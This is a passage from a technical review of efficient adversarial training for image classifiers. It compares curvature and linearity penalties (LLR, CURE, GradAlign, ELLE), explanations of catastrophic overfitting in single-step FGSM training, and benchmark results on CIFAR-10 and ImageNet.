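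The baseline still undermines the claim that two-step adversarial training must fail at this radius. It also took far less computation, with 6 passes per batch for 30 epochs, compared with an estimated 11 passes for LLR, presumably for the usual 110 epochs, on a larger network. LLR had higher clean accuracy, at 90.46% against the baseline's 82.15%, although some of that difference may come from the larger network. At a radius of 16/255, the tuned recipe's adversarial accuracy averaged only 9.92%, with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs, so some runs collapsed.

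### CURE: penalising curvature without a search

CURE (curvature regularisation), from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, drops the inner search instead of shortening it. It came out before LLR, and Qin and colleagues describe it as closely related to their own method.

CURE started from a measurement of how adversarial training changes the curvature of the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a ResNet-18 that had finished ordinary training and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial images. They did this rather than compare two networks trained from scratch, to isolate the effect of the adversarial images. They then estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the Hessian at 100 random test images. Before the extra training, a few eigenvalues were very large, so the loss curved sharply in a few directions and little in the rest. Afterwards the curvature was much lower. A network for SVHN,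 a collection of photographed house numbers, changed in the same way.

Their bounds on the smallest successful perturbation show why this should matter. Suppose the loss has to rise by c before the network makes a mistake, the input gradient has length G, and the loss is quadratic with its highest curvature ν in the direction of the gradient. The shortest perturbation that causes a mistake then has Euclidean length

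(G/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1 )

With G = 1 and c = 1, the length falls from 1 with no curvature to 0.5 when ν is 4 and 0.25 when ν is 24. If the gradient does not point in the direction of highest curvature, the formula gives a lower bound. The two directions were well aligned in practice, with an average cosine of 0.43 before the adversarial training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

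Lower curvature could still have been a side effect of adversarial training. To test this, they penalised curvature directly and checked whether robustness followed. Penalising every eigenvalue would require gradients in many directions, so CURE looks only where the curvature is likely to be highest:

1. Start from a network that has finished ordinary training.
2. Compute the input gradient ∇ℓ(x) at the clean image.
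3. Take the sign of each entry and divide by the length of the resulting vector, which gives a direction z of length 1.
4. Move a distance h in that direction and compute the input gradient there.
5. Add the squared length of the difference, ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖², to the ordinary loss, multiplied by a chosen weight.
6. Update the network's weights, and repeat for 20 epochs.

The distance h grows from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs. The paper gives pixel values on the 0–255 scale, where a step of 1.5 spread over 3,072 values would change each by only 0.027. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1 instead, each would change by the equivalent of about 6.9 on the 0–255 scale. This seems more likely, because 6.9 is close to the attack radius of 8. The scale is worth checking before reimplementing CURE, since the size of h determines whether the kinks between a ReLU network's linear pieces affect the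 penalty.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count two backward passes for CURE's penalty, against around ten for a strong attack. Their count leaves out the double backpropagation in the weight update, which has to differentiate through two input gradients. If passes are counted as they were for LLR, CURE needs about 10 in all, the same as four-step adversarial training. Much of CURE's reduction in training time therefore comes from needing only 20 epochs of further training.

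| CIFAR-10 network, radius 8/255 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.7% | not given |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 44.04% |

Without CURE, both networks had 0.0% adversarial accuracy. Reducing curvature is therefore enough to produce substantial robustness, without any training on the loss at perturbed images. This robustness seems genuine rather than a result of gradient obfuscation, because an attack that uses no gradients left the wide network with 44.5% accuracy, higher than the 41.1% under a 100-step gradient attack. AutoAttack lowered CURE's figures by less than three percentage points, similar to its effect on adversarial training.

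But CURE's accuracy under PGD attack is four to seven points lower than adversarial training's. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest this may be because adversarial training also has higher-order effects that a curvature penalty misses, or because they chose poor values for h and the penalty's weight.

Qin and colleagues retrained CURE on a Wide-ResNet-28-8, using softplus and their own training schedule. Its accuracy under their strongest attack was 45.43%, compared with 51.13% for LLR on the same network and 49.38% for LLR without its slope penalty. LLR without the slope penalty is the fairer comparison, because CURE has no slope penalty either. The difference suggests that searching for the most non-linear point adds about four percentage points compared with looking only in the direction of the gradient's sign, though other differences between the penalties may contribute.

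### Penalising only the slope

Another way to avoid the search is to penalise the input gradient itself. Finlay and Oberman also avoid double backpropagation. They compute the gradient's direction d, hold it fixed, and estimate the slope from two values of the loss:

( ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x) ) / h

Ordinary backpropagation can differentiate this expression because it contains no gradient that depends on the weights. They report that the method is considerably more efficient than double backpropagation on large networks, and they used it to train robust ImageNet networks in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. The method could also be applied to LLR, since the predicted change δᵀ∇ℓ(x) is also a slope in a fixed direction.

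Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues kept double backpropagation but tested a slope penalty on a much stronger network, a Swin-B vision transformer. They penalised the sum of the absolute entries of the input gradient, multiplied by the radius. This product is the largest predicted change within the radius, and one of LLR's reviewers had thought it was the natural quantity to penalise. Both robust networks in the table started from an ordinary pretrained network and were trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs.

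| Training | Passes per batch | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope penalty | 5 | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training, 3 steps at 4/255 | 8 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The slope penalty reached 92% of the robustness of adversarial training in 63% of the training time. The shortfall in robustness grows with the perturbation radius, as expected if bending matters more at larger distances. However, the adversarially trained network might have done better at the small radii if it had been trained at them.

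This is close to running LLR with λ set to zero, an experiment missing from the work on LLR. The result suggests that penalising slope alone can account for most of the robustness on ImageNet, at least in a network with smooth activations. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to a ResNet-50 with ReLU, clean accuracy fell sharply and robustness hardly improved. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation function, brought clean and adversarial accuracy close to those of adversarial training. A smooth network may already be close enough to linear that a separate linearity penalty adds less.

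### Random pairs instead of gradients

Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, avoided input gradients. For each image x, their method randomly sets each coordinate of a perturbation ρ to ε or −ε, then runs the network on x + ρ and x − ρ. It penalises the squared difference between the two outputs and a smoothed count of the ReLUs that are on for one image and off for the other.

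The two penalties detect different things. The output penalty measures slope but misses symmetric bending, because it is zero when the output rises by the same amount in both directions, as on the bowl from the earlier comparison. The ReLU penalty discourages bending, because a ReLU network bends only where a ReLU switches. Jin and Rinard got higher adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 by using both. The output penalty alone gave 20.11% and the ReLU penalty alone gave 24.87%, while the combination gave 40.54% under PGD and 36.90% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy was only 69.95%.

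Random perturbations help even though most of their effects cancel. For the weighted sum of 3,072 inputs from the introduction, a random pair typically differs by 0.035 and the worst pair by 1.93. But the average squared difference is 4ε² times the sum of the squared weights, so reducing it shrinks every weight and lowers the worst case too. The resulting limit on the worst case is loose by a factor of up to √3072, or about 55. To make the worst case small, training has to make the typical change tiny, which may help to explain the low clean accuracy.

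Jin and Rinard trained their network in 3 hours on one graphics card and compare this with 80 hours for standard PGD training. The 80-hour figure comes from another paper, and the comparison doesn't isolate the method's effect. Their method runs the network on three versions of each image, which takes about 6 passes per batch, compared with 16 for seven-step adversarial training. That would make training less than three times faster, so most of the 27-fold difference must have other causes, such as the size of the network, the hardware or the length of training.

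Jin and Rinard also trained a small network whose robustness an exact solver could prove. The solver verified 21.04% of the test images at 8/255, while 25.56% survived PGD and clean accuracy was 36.66%. The verified figure, which they call state of the art, is slightly above the 20.27% of an earlier network tested with an exact solver, but below the 32% and 35% their table lists for networks designed for certification.

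### Recent measurements of cost

The 2026 comparisons of training time use smaller datasets than ImageNet or concern a different kind of robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), a paper on stabilising gradient-based explanations of a network's answers, reports that explicit curvature penalties made training about four times slower. This agrees with the pass counts, which give slowdowns of 2.5 times for a slope penalty and 5 times for CURE.

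Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, timed fast training methods with a ResNet-18 on a set of medical images. ELLE, a more recent linearity penalty, was among the few earlier methods that stayed robust on these images, but the researchers group it with methods that need substantially more computation or memory. Their own method, SORA, measures non-linearity with little extra computation. Single-step adversarial training already computes one input gradient for the attack, and the weight update can supply a second at the perturbed image. SORA compares the two gradients and shortens the next attack step when they differ, instead of adding a penalty.

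Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, call the saving from curvature and linearity penalties "real but partial" because all of these penalties differentiate with respect to the input. Their method instead derives a few sensitive directions from the network's weights and the on and off states of its ReLUs, which the forward pass already computes, and penalises the network's response along those directions. These seem to be the relevant directions, since removing them from adversarial perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%.

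The penalty takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. It matches three-step adversarial training for perturbations up to 2% of the image's Euclidean length, and forty-step training up to 1.2%, but falls behind each beyond those limits. The experiments use only MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and Johnson and Rim don't claim that the useful range would be the same on higher-resolution images.

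## Catastrophic overfitting in single-step adversarial training

Adversarial training takes the least computation with FGSM, but a network trained this way can lose all its robustness within an epoch. Local linearity disappears at about the same time, so later linearity penalties try to prevent this failure in FGSM training, whereas LLR was meant to replace adversarial training altogether.

### When one step finds the worst perturbation

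FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear within the perturbation radius, because each coordinate then contributes separately to the change in loss. If the gradient changes within the radius, its sign at the clean image may differ from its sign further out.

Suppose the loss at a distance t from the image along the FGSM direction is 1 + 20t − 200t², and the radius is 0.1. Extrapolating linearly from the gradient at the image gives a rise of 2 at the full radius. But the loss rises only from 1 to 1.5 at half the radius, then falls back to 1 at the full radius, so the FGSM perturbation doesn't increase it. Training lowers the loss only at that perturbed point, so nothing in the objective flattens the peak at half the radius.

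FGSM doesn't need exact linearity, though, because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry. If every entry keeps its sign throughout the allowed range, moving a coordinate in the direction of its sign never lowers the loss, so FGSM still reaches the maximum. For example, FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation for the logistic classifier discussed earlier, even though its γ was as high as 1.523.

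### A collapse within one epoch

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with *gradient alignment*, the average over images x and random perturbations η of

cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) )

Here each coordinate of η is drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The cosine is the dot product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

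They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a radius of 8/255 and tracked it on the test images. At around epoch 23, it changed as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

An alignment of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, and 0.05 to about 87 degrees. After the collapse, the gradient at the clean image is almost useless for predicting the gradient at a nearby point. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so the single step had been almost as effective as PGD at raising the loss.

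To prevent catastrophic overfitting, Wong and colleagues proposed starting FGSM from a random point within the radius, taking a step of 1.25ε and clipping the result. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this only makes the overfitting start at a larger radius. In their tests, it raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 adversarial accuracy was 0%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disputed Wong and colleagues' suggestion that random starts help by making the training perturbations more diverse. To test it, they modified ten-step PGD so that every coordinate of the perturbation always ended at −ε or ε, as it does in FGSM. Adversarial accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD, so training did not need perturbations with values between −ε and ε.

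Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. With a step of α, the root-mean-square change per coordinate is

√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

For ε = 8/255 and α = 1.25ε, this is about 7.1/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should then work about as well. With early stopping, its adversarial accuracy was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for FGSM with random starts and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step of 8/255. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the image, where the linear prediction is more accurate.

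### A collapse caused by one filter

A deep network has so many parts that it is hard to tell which one destroys the alignment. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore trained a network with one convolutional layer of four 3 by 3 filters, followed by ReLUs and a linear output layer. With FGSM training at 10/255, this small network collapsed around epoch 6 in the same way as the ResNet.

One of the four filters had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector. In its standard form, this filter multiplies the central pixel by 4, subtracts the four pixels next to it and ignores the corners. The result is zero on a uniform patch, but independent noise in the five pixels changes the result ten times as much as it would change their average.

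This sensitivity ruins the alignment by changing which ReLUs are on. On clean images, the filter's output was mostly negative, so most of its ReLUs were off. Small random noise switched nearly half of them on. For a network with one filter and equal output weights, the alignment is the number of ReLUs that are on for both the clean and noisy images, divided by the geometric mean of the number on for each image. If 4 of 100 ReLUs are on for the clean image, 50 are on for the noisy one and 2 are on for both, the alignment is 2/√(4 × 50), or 0.14.

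After the collapse, one of the four filters and its output weights kept growing, unlike the other three. Setting this filter to zero raised the network's alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse. So a single filter can account for nearly all of the lost linearity, and the failure does not require a deep network or many weights. In deep networks, however, the researchers couldn't find particular filters that were responsible.

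They also explained that FGSM training works at first because random initial weights already provide alignment. For a very wide single-layer network with such weights, they proved that alignment is at least 0.5 at any radius and close to 1 at small radii. Their ResNet-18 started with an alignment of 0.85. Any loss of alignment must therefore happen during training.

### GradAlign

The remedy that follows from this is to train with FGSM and penalise poor alignment. Andriushchenko and Flammarion call their penalty GradAlign. It gives the objective

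average over (x, y) of [ ℓ(x + δ) + λ ( 1 − cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) ) ) ]

where δ is the FGSM perturbation and η is a fresh random one. GradAlign needs no inner search, and it ignores the length of the gradients. A steep loss costs nothing as long as the gradient keeps its direction, whereas LLR penalises the slope as well. GradAlign leaves the slope to adversarial training.

The results below are averages over five runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attacked using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts at the radius used in training.

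| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | Adversarial, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Adversarial, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

GradAlign is the only single-step method in the table that retains any robustness at 16/255. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255, but the accuracy of random-start FGSM also falls by two to three points at 8/255, so the drop does not indicate gradient obfuscation specific to GradAlign. Networks trained with GradAlign didn't collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs, or at radii of 24/255 and 32/255, although clean accuracy at 32/255 was only 23%.

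Training with GradAlign takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone, because GradAlign needs double backpropagation. Counting passes as in the previous section gives about 12 per batch, against 4 for FGSM, which agrees with the measured slowdown. Two-step PGD takes 6 passes and was slightly more robust at 8/255. GradAlign is therefore hard to justify at this standard radius, and its advantage is at larger radii, where two-step training also becomes unreliable. At 16/255, two-step PGD combined with GradAlign reached 29.80%, without the collapses that lowered the average for two-step PGD alone.

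Other penalties can also prevent the collapse at small radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested FGSM training with a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient and, in separate runs, with the curvature penalty from CURE. At 8/255, all three penalties prevented the collapse, with adversarial accuracy between 46.69% and 47.58%. At 16/255, the gradient-length penalty averaged 13.64%, with a standard deviation of 11 points between runs, while CURE's penalty reached a stable 25.38%. The two penalties that still worked at the larger radius both compare gradients at two points, whereas the gradient-length penalty only limits the slope at a single point.

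On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not overfit catastrophically at the usual radii. With a ResNet-50 at 4/255, it reached 30.6% robust accuracy, and GradAlign reached 30.5%. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed after about three epochs, even though a random start postpones collapse on CIFAR-10, while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. These are single runs, but they don't fit the idea that shorter perturbations, such as those a random start produces, are always safer.

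### ELLE and SEAT

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, removed the double backpropagation. Their penalty, ELLE, uses only values of the loss. A function is linear in a region if its value at every point between two others lies on the straight line joining their values, and ELLE tests this at random:

1. Draw two random points, a and b, within the radius around the image.
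2. Draw a random α between 0 and 1 and form the point between them, c = (1 − α)a + αb.
3. Compute the squared error [ ℓ(c) − (1 − α)ℓ(a) − αℓ(b) ]².
4. Add this error, times a weight λ, to the loss on the FGSM image.

For a smooth loss, the expression inside the square is approximately −½α(1 − α) times the second derivative of the loss along the line from a to b, times the squared distance between them. For the bowl 1 + 50δ² from earlier sections, with a = −0.1, b = 0.1 and α = ½, the straight line gives 1.5 at the midpoint. The actual loss there is 1, so the error is 0.5. The formula gives the same magnitude, ½ × ¼ × 100 × 0.2² = 0.5.

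The test also works on a loss that bends only at a kink and has zero second derivatives everywhere else. With a = 0, b = 0.1 and α = ½, the kinked loss from the same comparison has an error of 0.25. But ELLE penalises the average error at random points, while LLR searches for the point with the largest error. In thousands of dimensions, random points could easily miss a narrow bend that an attack would find.

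In a 30-epoch run on CIFAR-10, training took 5.06 minutes with FGSM alone, 6.29 with ELLE and 15.89 with GradAlign. ELLE added only 24% to FGSM's training time, even though it runs the network forwards and backwards on three extra points, which raises the number of passes per batch from 4 to 10. If time were proportional to passes, training would take 2.5 times as long. Small images probably leave spare capacity on the graphics card, so processing the extra points adds little time. The extra points do take up memory, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

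The paper also tests an adaptive version, ELLE-A, which starts with λ at zero, raises it to its maximum whenever the error is more than two standard deviations above its past average, and then lets it decay. The figures below are accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The LLR row uses a random perturbation instead of LLR's search, so it is not a test of the original method.

| Single-step training with | 8/255 | 16/255 |
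|---|---|---|
| LLR's linearity term, random perturbation | 42.18% | 16.92% |
| CURE | 43.60% | 18.25% |
| GradAlign | 44.66% | 17.46% |
| ELLE | 42.78% | 18.28% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% |
| For reference: PGD, 10 steps | 46.95% | 24.77% |

The penalties differ little in robustness, so ELLE's advantage is speed. None of them comes close to the robustness of ten-step training at 16/255, so preventing collapse is evidently not enough to make a one-step attack as good as a ten-step one.

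Longer training is a harder test, since some methods avoid catastrophic overfitting for 30 epochs but collapse later. In 200-epoch runs with a Wide-ResNet-28-10, ELLE's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 18.82% at 16/255 and 14.25% at 26/255, compared with 13.75% and 0.00% for N-FGSM (de Jorge et al., 2022). At 8/255, N-FGSM did better, with 41.86% against ELLE's 39.41%.

SEAT (Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training) also adds a local linearity term to single-step training. Li and Yu report that it reaches 51% accuracy under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, matching ten-step adversarial training with 3% of the computation. Even plain FGSM training needs almost a fifth as many passes per batch as ten-step PGD training, so most of that saving must come from something other than fewer passes per batch, such as fewer epochs.

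### Does linearity disappear first?

Restoring linearity with these penalties prevents the collapse, which is good evidence that lost linearity is part of the cause. A second test is whether linearity is lost before the collapse, but records taken once per epoch can't show the order because both happen within one epoch.

Teymourian and colleagues followed the collapse batch by batch using PertAlign, the cosine between the two input gradients that single-step training already computes. In FGSM training on CIFAR-10, PertAlign and gradient alignment both began to fall at about batch 3,775, while the accuracies under FGSM and PGD did not visibly separate until about batch 3,825. ELLE's error measure changed later than both cosines.

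Pan found a longer warning period with a related measure, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. This cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. In both results, alignment was lost before robustness, as the linearity explanation requires.

In Pan's experiment, 16% of the initially robust images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. These tended to be images whose correct class had a logit only slightly higher than that of the next class. The sudden fall in average accuracy is the end of a process that starts with these images.

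### A drift that the training loss barely registers

None of this explains why the optimiser moves towards weights with such a loss surface, or why it doesn't move back. To investigate, Pan trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM and saved both the current weights and their exponential moving average every 100 batches. The average keeps 99.95% of its old value at each batch and takes 0.05% from the current weights, so it reflects roughly the last 2,000 batches.

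Between two successive checkpoints, the current network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network stayed at 44% to 46% under the same attack. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this path, but after the collapse the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness along it.

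On this account, the weights drift along a direction in which the training loss is nearly flat. The optimiser follows the slope of that loss, so it does almost nothing to correct the drift.

This mostly complements the linearity account. The training loss is flat along this path because it is computed with FGSM, which stops finding harmful perturbations once local linearity is lost and the gradients are no longer aligned. A loss computed with PGD would have risen steeply. The drift adds an explanation of why training doesn't recover.

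The theory relies on Pan's assumption that the drift is random, with no preferred direction, so that averaging cancels it. He concedes that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, the case he measured, because the drift there eventually pulls the average along too. Something must be pushing the weights in that direction, but the theory doesn't explain what it is.

His remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. Healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points, and every collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6. He combined the reset with a training method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Without the reset, half of that method's runs collapse. With the reset, none of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.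 For plain FGSM training the reset gave only 38.34%, about the same as weight averaging without resets.

### Perturbations as hidden triggers

The label may be the source of the push. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. A network that learns to use this information can classify the training images without resisting the attack. This would explain why accuracy under FGSM after a collapse can be higher than on clean images, whereas a flat loss surface could explain only why the attack does no harm.

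*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea by analogy with backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images, and the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. Zhao and colleagues propose that FGSM perturbations act as weak triggers for the correct classes in a collapsing network.

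In their main experiment, they track the average FGSM direction for each class and add a term that pushes individual perturbations away from it. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation size of 16/255, random-start FGSM had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training without this term and 14.76% with it. They also found collapsed networks contain weights far from the typical size in their layer. Penalising these outliers prevented the collapse in all three runs and gave 15.70%, while an ordinary penalty on the squared weights did not work. One epoch of training on clean images could restore a collapsed network, though they warn that the collapse tends to return.

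The evidence for triggers is mixed. A trigger that reveals the class should look different for different classes. Zhao and colleagues found that the perturbations for different classes were distinct in a healthy network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one. They conclude that the class-specific part of the perturbation is weak. Their remedies may also restore linearity, so the success of those remedies doesn't favour triggers over the linearity explanation.

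### Is linearity necessary?

Sivashankar and Selvam (2021) questioned the linearity explanation more directly, concluding from experiments with a simple network that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent a collapse but isn't necessary. This agrees with the mathematics of FGSM, which depends on reliable gradient signs but can work despite a good deal of curvature. A fall in linearity therefore doesn't prove that a collapse is under way. For instance, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw alignment decline gradually during FGSM training on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255 without any collapse.

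Adding noise to the training images can also restore linearity, without a penalty. N-FGSM adds uniform noise of up to twice the perturbation radius before the FGSM step and doesn't clip the result. This takes no more computation than plain FGSM. Without clipping, the perturbations are longer, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a random start helps only by shortening them.

A penalty can help when noise alone is not enough. In 200-epoch runs by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, this time with a smaller network, N-FGSM collapsed at radii from 18/255 upwards on CIFAR-10 and from 8/255 upwards on SVHN. Adding ELLE-A prevented the collapse at every radius they tried. On ImageNet at 8/255, adversarial accuracy was 13.32% with N-FGSM alone, 12.40% with ELLE-A alone and 14.58% with both.

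On balance, the immediate cause of the collapse is that gradients become unreliable. This happens before the collapse and makes the training attack fail, and reversing it restores robust training. It is less clear why gradients become unreliable during training, but leaked label information and slow drift could both contribute.

### SORA: a shorter step instead of a penalty

If the attack fails because it overshoots, changing its length is another solution. Teymourian and colleagues found signs of overshooting in a network that had collapsed during FGSM training at 8/255. FGSM perturbations of 2/255 often fooled it, while those of 6/255 mostly failed. The hump in the first example would produce this effect, which they call *epsilon overfitting*.

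Their method, SORA, estimates the top of the hump by treating the loss along the attack direction as a parabola. Let r be the slope in that direction at the perturbed image, divided by the slope at the start. If the attack used a step of α, the best step is

α\* = α / (1 − r)

In the example, the slope is 20 at the start and 20 − 400 × 0.1 = −20 at the edge, so r is −1. The best step is 0.1/2 = 0.05, where the loss peaks. If r is 1 or more, the slope isn't falling, and SORA uses the longest step it allows.

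In practice, SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and averages r over recent batches. It uses the resulting step size, α\*, to attack the next batch. At a radius of 8/255, α\* is capped at 16/255 and reaches that cap when r is above about 0.68. It is about 5/255 when r is 0 and about 2.6/255 when r is −1. SORA then draws the step for each pixel value at random between zero and α\*.

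On CIFAR-10, the loss stayed so close to linear that SORA used the longest step almost throughout. Its step-size rule mattered more on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, where SORA kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. Removing the rule lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random step for each pixel lowered it only to 45.35%, although Teymourian and colleagues stress the value of varied perturbations. Nearly all of SORA's benefit seems to come from adapting the step to the shape of the loss.

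### Linearity penalties against other fast methods

Fast methods are hard to compare because their developers use different networks and training schedules. Zhao and colleagues found that GradAlign collapsed in all three of their runs at 16/255, although it was stable at that radius in the original experiments. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also had trouble tuning it at large radii. One possible reason is that the weight λ was too small, which also led to collapses at 16/255 in the original experiments.

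In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained 19 fast methods and two multi-step references the same way, with three runs of 100 epochs per method at a radius of 8/255. Pan used the same protocol and results in his study of weight drift. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for some of the methods.

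| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Training time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 min |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 min |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 min |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% | 49 min |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 min |

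Among the 19 fast methods, GradAlign ranks 10th on CIFAR-10, 7th on CIFAR-100 and 11th on Tiny-ImageNet. ELLE ranks 19th, 15th and 6th on the same datasets. ELLE comes last on CIFAR-10 mostly because it is unstable. Its standard deviation there is 25 points, which is consistent with two runs at about 47% and one collapsed run at about 3%. Without the collapse, it would have ranked 13th.

The strongest evidence against the penalties is the comparison with N-FGSM, which matches GradAlign to within about a point on all three datasets and trains almost three times as fast on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 10 hours, longer than the 7.9 hours for multi-step PGD. ELLE's speed advantage also shrank there. It took 2.4 times as long as plain FGSM, close to the 2.5 times expected from the number of passes.

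LIET prevents collapse by removing label information during training, and it has the best results of the 19 fast methods on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. This is some evidence that leaked labels are part of the problem. However, Pan and Yao helped design LIET and three other high-ranking methods, so an independent test would be useful.

The benchmark also makes collapses look milder than they are. Every fast method trains with averaged weights, and Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, so even plain FGSM scores 37% on CIFAR-10. This narrows the advantage of methods meant mainly to prevent collapse. The benchmark also covers only a radius of 8/255, whereas GradAlign and ELLE had their clearest advantages at 16/255 and above.

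## Ordinary overfitting, robust overfitting and clean accuracy

Smoothness penalties are older than the interest in adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun introduced double backpropagation in 1992 to improve networks' performance on new, unperturbed inputs, and many researchers still expect smoother classifiers to overfit less. Theoretical bounds support this expectation, but they are too loose to predict accuracy, and experiments on ordinary images have found little or no gain.

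### Why smoothness might help

Suppose a network's loss has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance in the input space. If a new image lies at a distance d from a training image with the same label, its loss is at most the training image's loss plus Ld. With a training loss of 0.1, an L of 2 and a distance of 0.2, the new image's loss can't exceed 0.5. The smaller L is, the more tightly the training loss bounds the loss on new images.

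Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) proves this by adding a smooth bump to a network's output. The bump is zero at every training example but not at one chosen test point, and its height depends on the weights. The original and altered networks train identically, yet their outputs at the test point change by different amounts.

The generalisation gap is the difference between the average loss on new examples and on training examples. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the gap scales with the Rademacher complexity of the functions the network could learn, which scales with their largest Lipschitz constant. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the functions' outputs can match random labels of +1 or −1 on the training inputs, taking the best match for each labelling and averaging over many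 labellings. A set of functions that can match random labels well can also memorise a training set.

For a linear classifier with two classes, this leads to a textbook margin bound. Let the weight vector have a Euclidean length of at most L, which is then also a Lipschitz constant for the score, and let every input have a length of at most B. Choose a margin ρ in advance. With probability at least 1 − q over the draw of the n training examples,

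test error ≤ (share of training examples with a margin below ρ) + 2LB / (ρ√n) + √( log(1/q) / 2n )

The first term counts the training examples that the classifier gets wrong or only narrowly right. The second is the complexity term, which grows with the slope and shrinks with more data or a larger margin. The third accounts for the chance that the training sample is unrepresentative.

### Why the bounds are loose

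The classifier from the introduction, with 3,072 weights of 0.01, has an L of 0.55. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, B is 55.4. With 50,000 training images and a ρ of 1, the complexity term is 0.27, so the bound allows a test error of 27% even for a classifier with no narrow margins. If the weights are four times as large, the term rises to 1.10 and the bound is useless, because no error rate exceeds 1.

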